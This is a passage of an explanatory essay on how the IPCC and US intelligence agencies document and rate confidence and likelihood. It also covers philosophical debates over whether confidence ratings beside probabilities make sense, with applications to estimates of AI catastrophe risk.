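The interviews about the 2019 reports covered a small sample of 12 authors and two members of the IPCC Bureau, its elected scientific leadership. Only two of the 14 had worked on a Working Group I report. The interviewees blamed the inconsistencies mainly on lack of time. Most IPCC authors do this work on evenings and weekends, on top of their normal jobs, and special reports have tighter schedules than the main assessments.

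Under that pressure, some teams wrote their sections first and added ratings later, once they knew which findings would go into the chapter's executive summary. One author was strongly encouraged to end each section with a sentence containing a rating. Under the guidance, authors should evaluate the evidence first. When a team rates a sentence it has already written, its traceable account may be only a justification for that sentence.

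Ratings can also become hard to trace when findings move from a chapter to the summary. Authors commonly merge two findings, each with its own rating, into a broader finding with a single new rating. For example, a chapter might contain a high-confidence finding that a drought will reduce harvests and a low-confidence finding that smaller harvests will drive people to migrate. If the summary says "drought will affect harvests and migration (medium confidence)", its rating matches neither of the originals, and a reader who goes back to the chapter will find no explanation for it. One interviewee's team carefully linked merged findings to the evidence, but this practice depended on the team.

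Few people outside a chapter team check any of this. Governments rarely discuss individual terms when they meet to approve the summary. Interviewees suggested that the ratings could be policed in the final stages by an outside editor or by the chapter's review editors, whose oversight had failed in the glacier case. They also suggested training, such as practice exercises on each chapter's subject.

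### An account for every key message

Federal law requires the US National Climate Assessment, a report on climate change, at least every four years. In the fifth assessment, published in 2023, each chapter ends with a separate traceable account for every key message, and all the accounts use the same three headings. The right-hand column shows what authors might write for the invented river finding above, a likely fall in summer flow of 10 to 30%.

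| Heading | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Description of evidence base | Flow records from five gauges and 12 model runs, with citations |
| Major uncertainties and research gaps | Nobody has measured how much groundwater feeds the river |
| Description of confidence and likelihood | All 12 runs fall within the range, but they share one rainfall dataset, so the team chose "likely" over "very likely" |

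Here, readers can go straight to the account for a particular message, whereas IPCC readers follow a section number and then have to search pages of text for the relevant reasoning. Under the last heading, authors are also expected to explain the rating itself, which the IPCC's 2010 definition of a traceable account doesn't clearly require. Authors can still write something perfunctory under a heading, but readers can easily see when they have. The format doesn't make ratings uniform across chapters, but readers can find out much more quickly why two ratings differ.

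In April 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the roughly 400 volunteers working on the sixth assessment. That summer, the federal website hosting the earlier assessments went offline. Archived copies exist, but links to the original site stopped working, so a reader who wanted to trace a finding had to know where else to look.

### Building ratings from systematic reviews

Climate research is growing too fast for IPCC authors to read it all. According to the IPCC briefing paper *Workshop on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems, Workshop on Methods of Assessment* (2026), each year brings about as many new studies as authors assessed in the first four assessment cycles combined. Authors mostly deal with this through traditional literature reviews, in which experts choose what to read and how much weight to give it. In *Recommendations for producing knowledge syntheses to inform climate change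 assessments*, Ford, Biesbroek and colleagues propose that assessments routinely commission reviews that follow a written protocol.

A *systematic review* is the best-known example. The reviewers fix a question, search the literature by a stated method, select studies by stated criteria, judge each study's quality and combine the results. Another team can repeat these steps and see where its answer differs.

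Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, propose basing IPCC confidence statements on systematic reviews. They argue that the present rules are hard to apply and often lead to ratings based on expert judgment without a replicable process. Michael Mastrandrea, lead author of the 2010 guidance, is one of the ten authors. The proposal covers quantitative studies of policies that governments have already tried, which matter mostly to Working Groups II and III. It includes intermediate steps for cases where no systematic review exists.

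An earlier version by Miersch and Minx, in *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, has four steps: define the question, summarize the evidence in a structured way, assess how certain it is, and write a traceable account of the process. The third step draws on GRADE, a system from medicine for rating how much confidence a body of evidence deserves. GRADE users typically consider five domains, which the table applies to an invented set of studies on whether a carbon tax reduces emissions.

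| Domain | What the assessor asks | A possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Do flaws in the studies distort the result? | A recession began in the same year as the tax |
| Inconsistency | Do the studies disagree without a clear reason? | Emissions fell in six countries and rose in four |
| Indirectness | Does the evidence fit the question? | The finding concerns India, but every study is European |
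| Imprecision | Is the estimate too vague? | The cut could be anywhere from 1 to 20% |
| Publication bias | Are unwelcome results missing? | Every small study reports a large cut |

If a team gives the carbon tax "medium confidence" because all the studies are European, a critic who knows of three good Indian studies can say exactly which judgment should change. The rating would then be checkable as well as traceable. Two chapters that filled in the same five rows would also be easier to compare, although teams could still disagree about how serious a problem must be to lower the rating.

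The method needs a body of similar studies on something that has already happened, so it suits carbon taxes far better than the collapse of an ice sheet. Nobody could use it to rate a probability of human extinction from AI, but it might work for some of the claims supporting that probability, such as how often a certain safety method has failed in tests.

### The Seventh Assessment Report

The IPCC appears to be keeping the 2010 guidance for the Seventh Assessment Report, now in preparation. It also left the guidance unchanged for the sixth, to keep that report consistent with the fifth. The workshop paper of February 2026 still explains confidence by the grid of evidence and agreement and cites the 2010 note as its source. It treats GRADE as a complement that could supply more detailed advice for particular kinds of evidence. The workshop's steering committee wrote the paper and the IPCC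 has not formally endorsed it, so it is good evidence of current practice but not an IPCC decision.

The IPCC is due to review its general procedures, and new guidance could still appear. It would come late for Working Group I, whose first draft was open to outside experts from 10 August to 2 October 2026, according to the IPCC (2026). Authors would have to rate findings they had already drafted.

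In this cycle, every chapter team for the special report on cities must file a new record, a declaration of how it used AI. Authors may use AI tools for tasks such as searching the literature, but not to write assessment text or draw scientific conclusions. The IPCC workshop paper adds that confidence and likelihood ratings need human judgment, because general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident.

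## Sourcing and confidence rules in US intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts often rely on secret sources, such as an informant or an intercepted call, which readers can't look up the way they can the studies behind an IPCC rating. US agencies still wrote unusually detailed rules for recording the evidence behind a judgment, after a very public mistake.

### From the Iraq estimate to Directive 203

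In October 2002, the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the intelligence agencies, published the estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The United States invaded Iraq the following March, and investigators did not find the weapons the estimate had described. Congress responded to this failure and to the attacks of September 2001 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

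The act required ODNI to review the agencies' reports regularly. According to the U.S. Code (2015), reviewers should check whether a report drew on all available intelligence, described the quality of its sources, expressed uncertainty properly, separated intelligence from the analyst's assumptions and judgments, and considered alternatives where appropriate.

Thomas Fingar, who led the reform of analysis at ODNI, recalls in *From Mandate to Results* (2024) that analysts resented the act for blaming all of them for the errors of a few. He says that most of its requirements repackaged what good analysts already did. But agencies had no common training or grading standards at the time, so a manager couldn't safely assume that another agency's work was sound.

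ODNI put the act's standards into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and revised the directive in 2015. *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024) counts four standards for analysts' methods in the act, eight in the first directive and nine in the revision. Five of the nine matter most for tracing a judgment to its evidence.

| Standard | What analysts should put in a report |
|---|---|
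| Source quality | Where the information comes from, and what affects its credibility, such as a source's access, motive or bias |
| Uncertainty | How likely the event is, how good the basis for that judgment is, and what causes the uncertainty |
| Evidence, assumption and judgment | Which statements report intelligence, which ones the analyst assumes and which ones the analyst concludes |
| Alternatives | Other plausible explanations or outcomes, and signs that would change their likelihood |
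| Change of view | Whether the judgment differs from earlier published ones, and what new information or reasoning changed it |

When an argument depends on an assumption, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) also asks analysts to explain how the judgment would change if the assumption were wrong. A note on changes of view would have helped readers of Hinton's various figures for AI risk see whether he had changed his mind or was answering different questions.

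Under another standard, accuracy, analysts should specify the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, and shouldn't dodge hard judgments to avoid being wrong. The vague IPCC findings that the InterAcademy Council criticized would not meet this standard. Analysts should also use all the relevant information available and identify critical gaps in it, which is the directive's version of Carnap's requirement of total evidence.

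### Likelihood and confidence in separate sentences

Analysts who state a likelihood must take their terms from one of two parallel lists.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
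| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

If a report mixes the two lists, it must include a note that the paired terms mean the same thing. Unlike the IPCC's ranges, the US ranges overlap only at their endpoints, so a "likely" event is at most 80% probable. An 85% chance is "very likely" to a US intelligence analyst but only "likely" to an IPCC author. The US scale also has no term for a probability below 1%, which is awkward for rare disasters. An analyst could only call an event with one chance in a thousand "remote", the same term used for one chance in 25.

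Verbal categories also lose information. Forecasts of 57% and 79% both become "likely", although 57% is close to even odds. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues replaced the numbers in 888,328 geopolitical forecasts with coarser categories, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, and found that accuracy consistently fell.

Analysts may also rate their confidence in a judgment, usually as low, moderate or high. This rating can reflect the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

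A National Intelligence University paper, written around 2019 and released by ODNI (2024), describes the origin of the rule that analysts state probability and confidence separately. Senior officials had complained that they couldn't understand sentences that contained both. In 2013, Robert Cardillo, a deputy director at ODNI, issued guidance that defined probability as the chance that an event would happen and confidence as the analyst's degree of conviction in the judgment, which mainly reflected trust in the sources. Cardillo ordered separate statements in the council's reports and the President's Daily Brief, and the 2015 directive extended the rule to every agency.

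The officials' point was reasonable, since even the IPCC authors surveyed by Kause and colleagues misread "likely" when it appeared with "medium confidence". Putting the two terms in separate sentences might make that mistake less common, but it wouldn't explain what confidence means.

### Confidence levels that nobody had defined

The 2002 Iraq estimate stated confidence levels without clear criteria, and the 2007 directive required analysts to give a level of confidence but did not define it. The university paper shows that most agencies settled on the same three levels but disagreed about how to assign them. All put the most weight on the quality of sources, but some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. "Moderate confidence" could therefore mean mediocre sources at one agency and excellent sources on a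 hard question at another.

The paper also points out that analysts use the same factors to judge both likelihood and confidence. It offers two invented forecasts about a country called Sylvania. One forecast is that Sylvania will probably invade its neighbour tomorrow, with moderate confidence, which makes sense. The other is that it will almost certainly invade, with low confidence, which the paper considers nonsensical. Weak evidence can't support near-certainty, so the two ratings aren't fully independent. (Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser have proposed a more precise account, in which confidence partly reflects how far new information could move the estimate.)

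The 2015 revision did not end the confusion. Several agencies were still issuing new or revised guidance in 2018, and analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most reports. The paper offers four options:

- *Reinforce* the existing levels with clear, common criteria, after a trial that is allowed to fail.
- *Refine* the concept itself, which has its roots in statistics and may not suit qualitative analysis.
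- *Replace* confidence levels with some other way of conveying uncertainty.
- *Do nothing*.

The paper does not choose among the options and asks readers to vote in a survey. It argues that better guidance alone probably would not be enough, because the concept of confidence itself appears to be the problem. The directive still has no criteria for the three confidence levels. It lists factors on which confidence "may be based", so two agencies can keep using different criteria without breaking the rules.

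### Endnotes and source descriptions

Under ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts write a numbered endnote whenever they name a source in the text or when part of the analysis, including an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level, depends on one. The endnote should cite the most original usable source and give its producer, date, page number and an identifier, so that a reader with the right clearance can retrieve it.

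A *source descriptor* gives readers the information they need to judge a source, such as how an informant learned something, whether the informant has a motive to lie, and how old the information is. A *source summary statement* assesses all the sources together. It should cover their strengths and weaknesses, identify the most important sources, and note where they corroborate or contradict each other. ODNI strongly encourages these summary statements but doesn't require them.

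Such endnotes are more precise than an IPCC reference to a chapter section because each one is attached to a particular statement. Readers learn less from them about what the analyst read and set aside. Analysts may append further references for background, but not merely to show how widely they searched. The standard on argumentation asks for significant contrary information, but readers can tell whether an analyst considered a particular contrary report only if the text mentions it.

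In a crisis, analysts may send out a report without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. They must also keep a record of sources that would otherwise leave none, such as phone calls, for at least a year. If a forecast has a stated time horizon, they keep the record for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. Analysts could therefore discard their notes of a call halfway through the ten-year forecast it supported, before anyone knows whether the forecast was right.

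### From a bare claim to a compliant paragraph

The Defense Intelligence Agency requires analysts to write "likely" instead of "more likely", and to assess events or actions instead of mental states, according to War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition*. For example, the sentence "Norland seems more likely to want a missile test soon", about an invented country, breaks both rules. "More likely" has no stated comparison, and nobody can observe what a country wants. The sentence also leaves "soon" undefined.

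The analyst rewrites the sentence as "Norland will likely test its new missile by 30 June", which anyone can score in July. A paragraph that follows both directives might then read:

> Norland will likely test its new missile by 30 June. Satellite images from 3 May show fuel trucks at the launch site (endnote 1), and a ministry official reported on 9 May that engineers must be ready by mid-June (endnote 2). We assume that the trucks are there for a launch rather than a drill. If that is wrong, a test by 30 June is unlikely. We have moderate confidence in our judgment, because the images are clear but the official heard the order second-hand. Norland is unlikely to be staging the activity for leverage in July's trade talks, but we would reconsider if the trucks left. In March, before we had the images and the official's report, we judged a test unlikely.

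Endnote 2 would identify the report and add a descriptor, perhaps noting that the official has been reliable since 2019 but has no direct access to launch orders. In a source summary statement, the analyst could explain that the judgment depends mainly on the images, and that the official's report agrees with them but comes from one person.

If the official turns out to have lied, a reader can see which part of the argument fails and what is left. But the paragraph doesn't explain why the two pieces of evidence make a launch "likely" rather than "very likely". The directive asks analysts to explain the basis of their uncertainty, which they can do without deriving the probability. Suppose the analyst added that Norland had launched a missile within two months on seven of the ten earlier occasions when fuel trucks arrived. A colleague could then check the records and see that 70% falls within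 the range for "likely".

### How reviewers grade reports

ODNI reviewers grade a sample of each agency's reports, and the agencies also run their own reviews. ODNI's 26-page rating scale is not public, but Tim van Gelder, whose research group at the University of Melbourne has studied it, describes how it works. For most standards, a rater awards 0 points for poor, 1 for fair, 2 for good and 3 for excellent, and explains the score in written comments. Two raters assess each report and can agree on a joint evaluation, which a third rater then checks.

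Van Gelder's group tested whether raters agree by having 15 people with postgraduate training in the humanities grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The raters used a slightly adapted scale and practiced for two hours first. The group measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is close to 1 when raters give the same report nearly the same score and close to 0 when the scores depend mostly on who is rating. Values below 0.40 count as poor.

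The result was 0.37 for a single rater, 0.50 for the average of two raters, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for all fifteen. Dropping the standard on charts and other visuals raised the figure for three raters to 0.76, about as much as doubling the number of raters would have. The official process also uses three people, which is reassuring, but they don't average independent ratings. The participants also had no intelligence experience, and real reports are probably harder to grade.

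Agreement doesn't prove that the scores measure good reasoning. Participants complained that the scale rewarded box-ticking, such as using blatant headings to separate assumptions from facts without separating them well. One noticed that a report with an unexplained probability could earn a "fair", while a report that explained its probability badly lost points. If analysts notice this too, they have an incentive to leave out their reasoning, which would defeat the directive's purpose.

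Van Gelder adds that summing the scores would let a report with terrible logic do well overall by collecting points elsewhere. He doesn't know whether ODNI computes such totals. But he reports that in the study *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, scores from the scale broadly matched his own team's judgments of quality, which used a different method.

Bishop says that grades have steadily improved under the directive. He cites a 2011 article by Richard Immerman, a former head of the ODNI office that evaluates reports, so the evidence is old and comes from an insider. According to a 2023 NDU Press article, the Defense Department's intelligence agencies as a whole have not met the directive's core principles. Bishop says that even many critics accept that the standards are better than what came before and raise the quality of the weakest work.

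### Whether rigorous reports are more accurate

If the standards improve reasoning, reports that follow them should contain better forecasts. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, tested this on reports from a training course for analysts in the Dutch armed forces. They could use 105 of the 248 reports. The largest excluded group, 92 reports, described a situation without predicting anything.

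The researchers scored each report on seven of the nine standards, and the average was 8.2 out of a possible 21 points. They then searched news archives to see whether the predicted events had happened, converted the verbal probabilities into numbers and calculated Brier scores, for which lower is better.

More rigorous reports had somewhat better (lower) Brier scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36, so differences in rigour account for only about 13% of the variation in ranks. The relationship looked stronger when Manger and van der Weide judged forecasts only by whether they were on the right side of 50%. A randomly chosen successful forecast would come from a more rigorous report than a randomly chosen failed one about three times in four. This comparison left out 25 forecasts of "even chance", which favour neither outcome. Those forecasts came from less rigorous reports than the successful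 ones did, and the events they described happened only 28% of the time, so some of the trainees may have written "even chance" because they didn't know.

Describing sources, separating evidence from assumptions and considering alternatives are the standards that do most to make a judgment traceable. Individually, scores on these standards had no significant relationship with accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. But sourcing scores averaged only 0.65 out of 3 and none exceeded 2, so the study had hardly any well-sourced reports to compare with the others.

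The study also can't show that rigour causes accuracy, because a talented trainee may be better at both writing and forecasting. The trainees used only open sources and wrote for fictional customers. Manger and van der Weide suggest that the American scale may not suit Dutch reports, but their results seem to fit equally well with the simpler explanation that good documentation makes a limited difference to a forecast's accuracy. Good documentation could still be valuable, because a reader can use a well-sourced report to find out why a forecast was wrong.

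Evidence from American agencies is thin. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports with an internal market in which staff from across the agencies could bet on the same events. The reports described likelihoods in words, so five experienced analysts were asked to estimate the numbers. Stastny and Lehner concluded that the market was more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, disputes this and notes that the analysts had first given their own forecasts on the same questions, which could have influenced how they read the reports. The comparison also doesn't show whether reports that follow Directive 203 closely are more accurate than those that don't.

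Tests are scarce partly because many people in the agencies don't want them. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, by Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, reports that many resist scientific measurement of forecasts and prefer to have reviewers critique the analysis.

### A check from the inside

Almost all of this checking happens out of public view. ODNI requires agencies to remove sourcing information before they publish a report. In the Norland example, the public would see "likely" and "moderate confidence", but not the endnotes or the descriptor explaining how the official learned of the order. Someone with clearance and access to the sources could show that the judgment is badly supported, but an outsider could only wait until July to see whether Norland tested the missile.

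In December 2025, Congress repealed the requirement that it receive an annual briefing on ODNI's reviews, according to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*. Until December 2027, ODNI must still report each year on complaints about breaches of Directive 203, including the number of incidents and the reports concerned.

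## Whether a confidence rating beside a probability makes sense

The IPCC and the US intelligence agencies both allow authors to state a confidence level as well as a probability, but neither has defined exactly what the confidence level measures. A common Bayesian objection is that no definition could justify the practice, because the probability a person states should already reflect everything they are unsure about. On this view, a second rating would either repeat the probability or muddle it.

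Suppose a forecaster has two models of a disaster and considers them equally likely to be right. One gives a 2% chance and the other 18%. The forecaster's credence should be the average, 10%, which already includes the doubt about the models. If the forecaster adds "medium confidence" because of that doubt, a reader may discount the estimate a second time, much as the IPCC authors in Kause and colleagues' survey did.

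The InterAcademy Council committee concluded that the confidence scale seems redundant wherever authors use the likelihood scale. It gave the example of rolling two sixes with a pair of fair dice. The probability is 1/36, or about 3%, which counts as "extremely unlikely" because that term covers anything below 5%. One could have very high confidence that two sixes are extremely unlikely, but it would be simpler to say only that they are extremely unlikely.

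The dice example is a weaker objection to confidence ratings than it looks. The dice are fair by assumption, so confidence could only be very high, and a rating that can take only one value is useless. A better test is a case where two people could give the same probability on better or worse grounds.

### Two readings of the IPCC scales

The philosopher Nicolas Wüthrich distinguished two ways to read the IPCC's rules (Wüthrich (2016), in *Conceptualizing uncertainty*). On one reading, the scales are substitutes that both express how likely a finding is to be true. Authors use likelihood terms if they have a statistical analysis, a model or a formal survey of experts, and confidence levels if they don't. "Very high confidence" then means roughly "very likely", as it officially did in the 2007 reports. If this reading is right, the committee's complaint is too, because an author who uses both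 scales for one finding says the same thing twice.

On the other reading, which Wüthrich thinks fits most cases, the likelihood term reports what a particular study or model found, and the confidence level expresses how far the authors trust that result. Suppose 95% of a model's runs show a river drying up by 2050, but the model handles groundwater badly. The authors could write "very likely (low confidence)" without contradicting themselves. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* similarly separates direct uncertainty about a fact from indirect uncertainty about the evidence behind it. But a city planner who reads "very likely (low confidence)" still doesn't know how likely the authors think the river is to dry up.

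IPCC authors sometimes account for doubt about their models by changing the likelihood term. Harris's thesis, *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, discusses their projections of warming by the end of this century. Under the lowest emissions scenario, the middle 90% of the model results ran from 0.3 to 1.7°C. The IPCC authors called that range "likely" (at least 66% probable) instead of "very likely" (at least 90%), because the models might leave something out. In effect, they moved up to 24 percentage points of probability outside the range. A Bayesian would approve, since the probability now includes the doubt about the models. But when a confidence level follows such a likelihood, readers can't tell whether it expresses the same doubt again or a different one.

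### The weight of the evidence

The usual defence of adding a confidence rating to a probability goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who distinguished the weight of evidence from the direction it points. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, explains the distinction with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either black or white. Someone has drawn twice from one urn, replacing the ball each time, and got one black and one white. The same person has drawn a million times from the other urn and got black half the time. The person's credence that the next ball will be black is one half for both urns.

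Drawing another black ball affects the two credences differently. If every mix of black and white seemed equally likely at the start, the credence for the first urn rises to (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or about 0.6, because two of the three balls drawn have been black. The credence for the second urn changes by far less than one part in a million, because the person is practically certain that exactly 50 of its balls are black.

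Bayesians such as Brian Skyrms and James Joyce explain the weight of evidence in terms of a credence's *resilience*, meaning how little the person expects new evidence to move it. They concede that a credence of one half doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it, but they argue that its resilience does. If they are right, an expert could use a confidence rating to report resilience without contradicting the idea that the credence already includes all of their uncertainty.

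Hill thinks weight should also affect decisions. In standard Bayesian theory, a person should be indifferent between betting on black from the first urn and from the second, because the credences are equal. Many people prefer the second urn, and Hill thinks they may be rational. He proposes that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs to justify acting on it. For a small bet on the first urn, a probability of one half is good enough. For a large bet, the person might trust only that the probability lies between one quarter and three quarters, and could cautiously use the lower figure to value the bet. The probability for the second urn would still be one half, so the person would prefer it.

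That caution can lead someone to turn down a certain profit. Someone who values a ticket paying a dollar on black at 25 cents would, by the same reasoning, value a ticket paying a dollar on white at 25 cents. If each ticket costs 40 cents, this person refuses each one when offered it alone, although the two together cost 80 cents and are certain to pay a dollar. A Bayesian would regard that as a reason to ignore weight when placing bets. Hill's view has defenders, but a confidence rating can be worth publishing even if he is wrong.

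### Two experts at 10%

Ana and Ben both give a 10% chance of a certain catastrophe, and both are waiting for the same study.

| | If the study is reassuring | If the study is alarming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9% (chance 1/2) | 11% (chance 1/2) | 10% |
| Ben | 2% (chance 5/6) | 50% (chance 1/6) | 10% |

Bayesian theory requires a person's present credence to equal the average of the credences they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who expects to end up at 12% on average should move to 12% now. Ana's average is ½ × 9% + ½ × 11%, and Ben's is ⅚ × 2% + ⅙ × 50%. Both averages equal their present credence of 10%, so both experts are coherent. They disagree about how informative the study would be. Ben thinks an alarming result is nine times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, while Ana thinks it is only about 1.1 times as likely.

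This matters when deciding whether to wait for the study. Suppose the catastrophe would cost 100 units and a safeguard that is sure to prevent it costs 20. At 10%, the expected loss is 10, so neither expert would buy the safeguard today. Ana wouldn't buy it after the study either, because even at 11% it costs more than it saves, so the study is worthless to her. Ben would buy it after an alarming result, for an expected saving of 50 − 20 = 30 units. He gives that result a one-in-six chance, so he should be willing to pay up to 5 units for the study. A government that hears only "10%" from each of them can't tell that Ben's estimate supports funding the study and Ana's doesn't.

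A statement about resilience also has an advantage over the probability itself, because others can check it before any catastrophe. If the study comes out and Ana moves to 30%, she was wrong about how much she could learn from it. She could make her statement look correct by refusing to change her mind, so she should say in advance which findings would move her to 9% and which to 11%.

Resilience makes sense even for one-off events such as human extinction. Harris objects that the Bayesians' examples always involve beliefs about objective chances. In the urn case, the credence depends on beliefs about how many balls are black, and each draw provides evidence about that number. Harris sees nothing similar in the case of extinction. But Ana and Ben need only opinions about what the study might find and what each result would mean, not an objective chance of catastrophe.

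Harris is right, though, that an estimate's resilience can be high when its weight is low, and vice versa. Ben may have read hundreds of papers and still expect his estimate to change a lot because a decisive experiment is under way. Ana may know almost nothing but expect her estimate to change little because she thinks the study is badly designed. A rating of "high confidence" that means only "unlikely to change" could therefore reflect either a great deal of evidence or little prospect of getting more.

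Interpreting confidence as resilience also doesn't fit IPCC practice. The IPCC generally tells authors to leave out the likelihood when confidence is too low. Harris cites a finding, given with low confidence and no likelihood, that thawing permafrost will release between 50 and 250 billion tonnes of carbon this century in a high-emissions scenario. If "low confidence" means that the authors' credence might easily change, readers need to know that credence, which could be 60% or 99%.

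### Nested probability ranges

Helgeson, Bradley and Hill (2018), in *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment*, tried to give the IPCC a consistent way to use probability and confidence ratings together. They start from a puzzle in the Fifth Assessment Report, which rated climate sensitivity as likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C, with high confidence, and very unlikely to be above 6°C, with medium confidence. If the first range has a probability of at least 66%, at most about a third remains for all other values, so a sensitivity above 6°C is "unlikely". Because this follows from a high-confidence finding, it should presumably have high confidence too. Yet the report assigned only medium confidence to its finding that values above 6°C are very unlikely.

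A confidence rating beside a probability makes sense if the confidence applies to a probability range instead of to the outcome. Experts can then have medium confidence that the chance of exceeding 6°C is below 10%, and high confidence that it is below a third. The wider range is easier to support because it is less precise.

In the mathematical structure behind these ratings, each confidence level has a set of probability distributions, and the set for a higher level contains all those from the lower levels and usually more. The reported range runs from the smallest probability in the set to the largest. Suppose a panel on AI risk considers five models. The two it trusts most give an 8% and a 12% chance of a catastrophe, and the other three give 3%, 20% and 30%. The panel could report 8 to 12% with medium confidence and 3 to 30% with high confidence. If it reported the wide range with medium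 confidence and the narrow one with high confidence, it would contradict itself, and an outsider could spot that without knowing anything about AI.

Helgeson and colleagues think confidence, used this way, expresses something like Keynes's weight. They point out that the likely range for climate sensitivity was the same in the fifth IPCC report as in the first, although research grew enormously in between. A likelihood term alone would not show that progress.

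*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of the proposal, argues that the IPCC could not apply it coherently. It considers several interpretations of the probability distributions. If they are estimates of an objective chance, they don't suit climate sensitivity, because the planet has only one sensitivity and the spread mostly reflects what scientists don't know about it. If they are credences based on all the evidence, IPCC authors would need a whole set of them, but researchers have rarely produced even one. They would also need a principled way to rank the credences, and the critique identifies none. If they are the distributions published in individual studies, each leaves out most of the evidence, so nobody should adopt any of them as a credence.

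The critique also rejects the link with Keynes. The panel above goes from medium to high confidence by widening its range, without reading anything new, so the confidence level can't be measuring the amount of evidence.

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* to a comment that recommended against adopting their proposal. They defend trading precision for confidence and attribute the opposition to "an overzealous Bayesianism" that doesn't suit the IPCC. They also say that they don't require any specific procedure for producing confidence judgments, and that IPCC authors used a version of the disputed procedure in the Sixth Assessment Report.

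The critique seems right about Keynes. The confidence rating measures how well the available evidence supports a particular range, which is sensible to report but isn't the amount of evidence. The ranking problem is harder to answer. Another panel might trust the 20% model as much as the first two and report 8 to 20% with medium confidence. Hill has proposed a scale for calibrating confidence between people, and without something like it, readers couldn't compare the two panels' ranges.

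### Three components of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, think that "confidence" fails in intelligence reports because it combines three separate things.

- *Reliability of available evidence* is how far a judgment rests on evidence about the case at hand rather than on the analyst's prior assumptions.
- *Range of reasonable opinion* is how widely sensible people could differ about the right probability.
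- *Responsiveness to new information* is how much the analyst expects further work to change the estimate, given the time and money available.

An estimate's responsiveness to new information is the opposite of its resilience, except that responsiveness depends on what research people will actually do. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030, as it looked when they wrote. Any estimate would have been speculative and open to dispute, but further study was unlikely to change it in time to be useful.

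In 2007, after analysts had found a secret nuclear reactor in Syria, CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush that it was of course part of a weapons programme. But the analysts had found no other parts of the programme, so Hayden could offer this judgment only with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike. Hayden's combination of near-certainty and low confidence made sense, although the National Intelligence University paper described earlier calls such a combination nonsensical. His near-certainty came mostly from background assumptions about what such a reactor is for, and by adding "low confidence" he warned the president of that.

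Two other components of confidence, how much analysts disagreed and how much more they could learn, mattered in the search for Osama bin Laden. The head of the CIA team put the chance that he was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When President Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the team trusted its methods after recent successes, whereas the failure over Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama had also asked for other ways to gather information about the compound. By the spring of 2011, the agencies had run out of them, so waiting would probably have taught him little, and he ordered the raid.

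Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether decision-makers notice such differences. They gave 223 national security professionals three invented scenarios, including a hostage rescue. Each scenario stated a probability and a high or low value for each component, all assigned at random. Participants then rated on seven-point scales whether to act, whether to gather more information, and whether acting would be unethical or hard to defend in public.

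All three components affected the answers. As one would hope, responsiveness had its largest effect on the decision to wait, at least twice its effect on any other answer. When the analysts in the scenario largely agreed, the prospect of learning more raised support for waiting from 4.3 to 5.2. When they disagreed, it made less difference (5.0 against 5.3), apparently because participants already wanted to wait. The effect of reliability of evidence on support for action was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance.

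In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online each made ten political forecasts and rated all three components on five-point scales. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. For Hillary Clinton's chances in the 2016 election, for example, they thought that their evidence was unusually good and that they were unlikely to change their minds, but also that reasonable people could easily disagree. The differences between components followed consistent patterns across questions, so they weren't just noise.

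These results show that people can tell the components apart and react sensibly to them. Their ratings may still be inaccurate, since neither experiment checked whether the forecasts people called stable stayed the same.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, takes a different approach to AI. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he objects that p(doom) mixes randomness with ignorance. He would still let policymakers ask for the probability, but would also have them ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

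His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank.

| Quantity | What it counts | Value for a star |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | sides known to have a star | 1/6 |
| Plausibility | sides that could have a star | 4/6 |
| Probability | share of stars among the sides seen | 1/3 |

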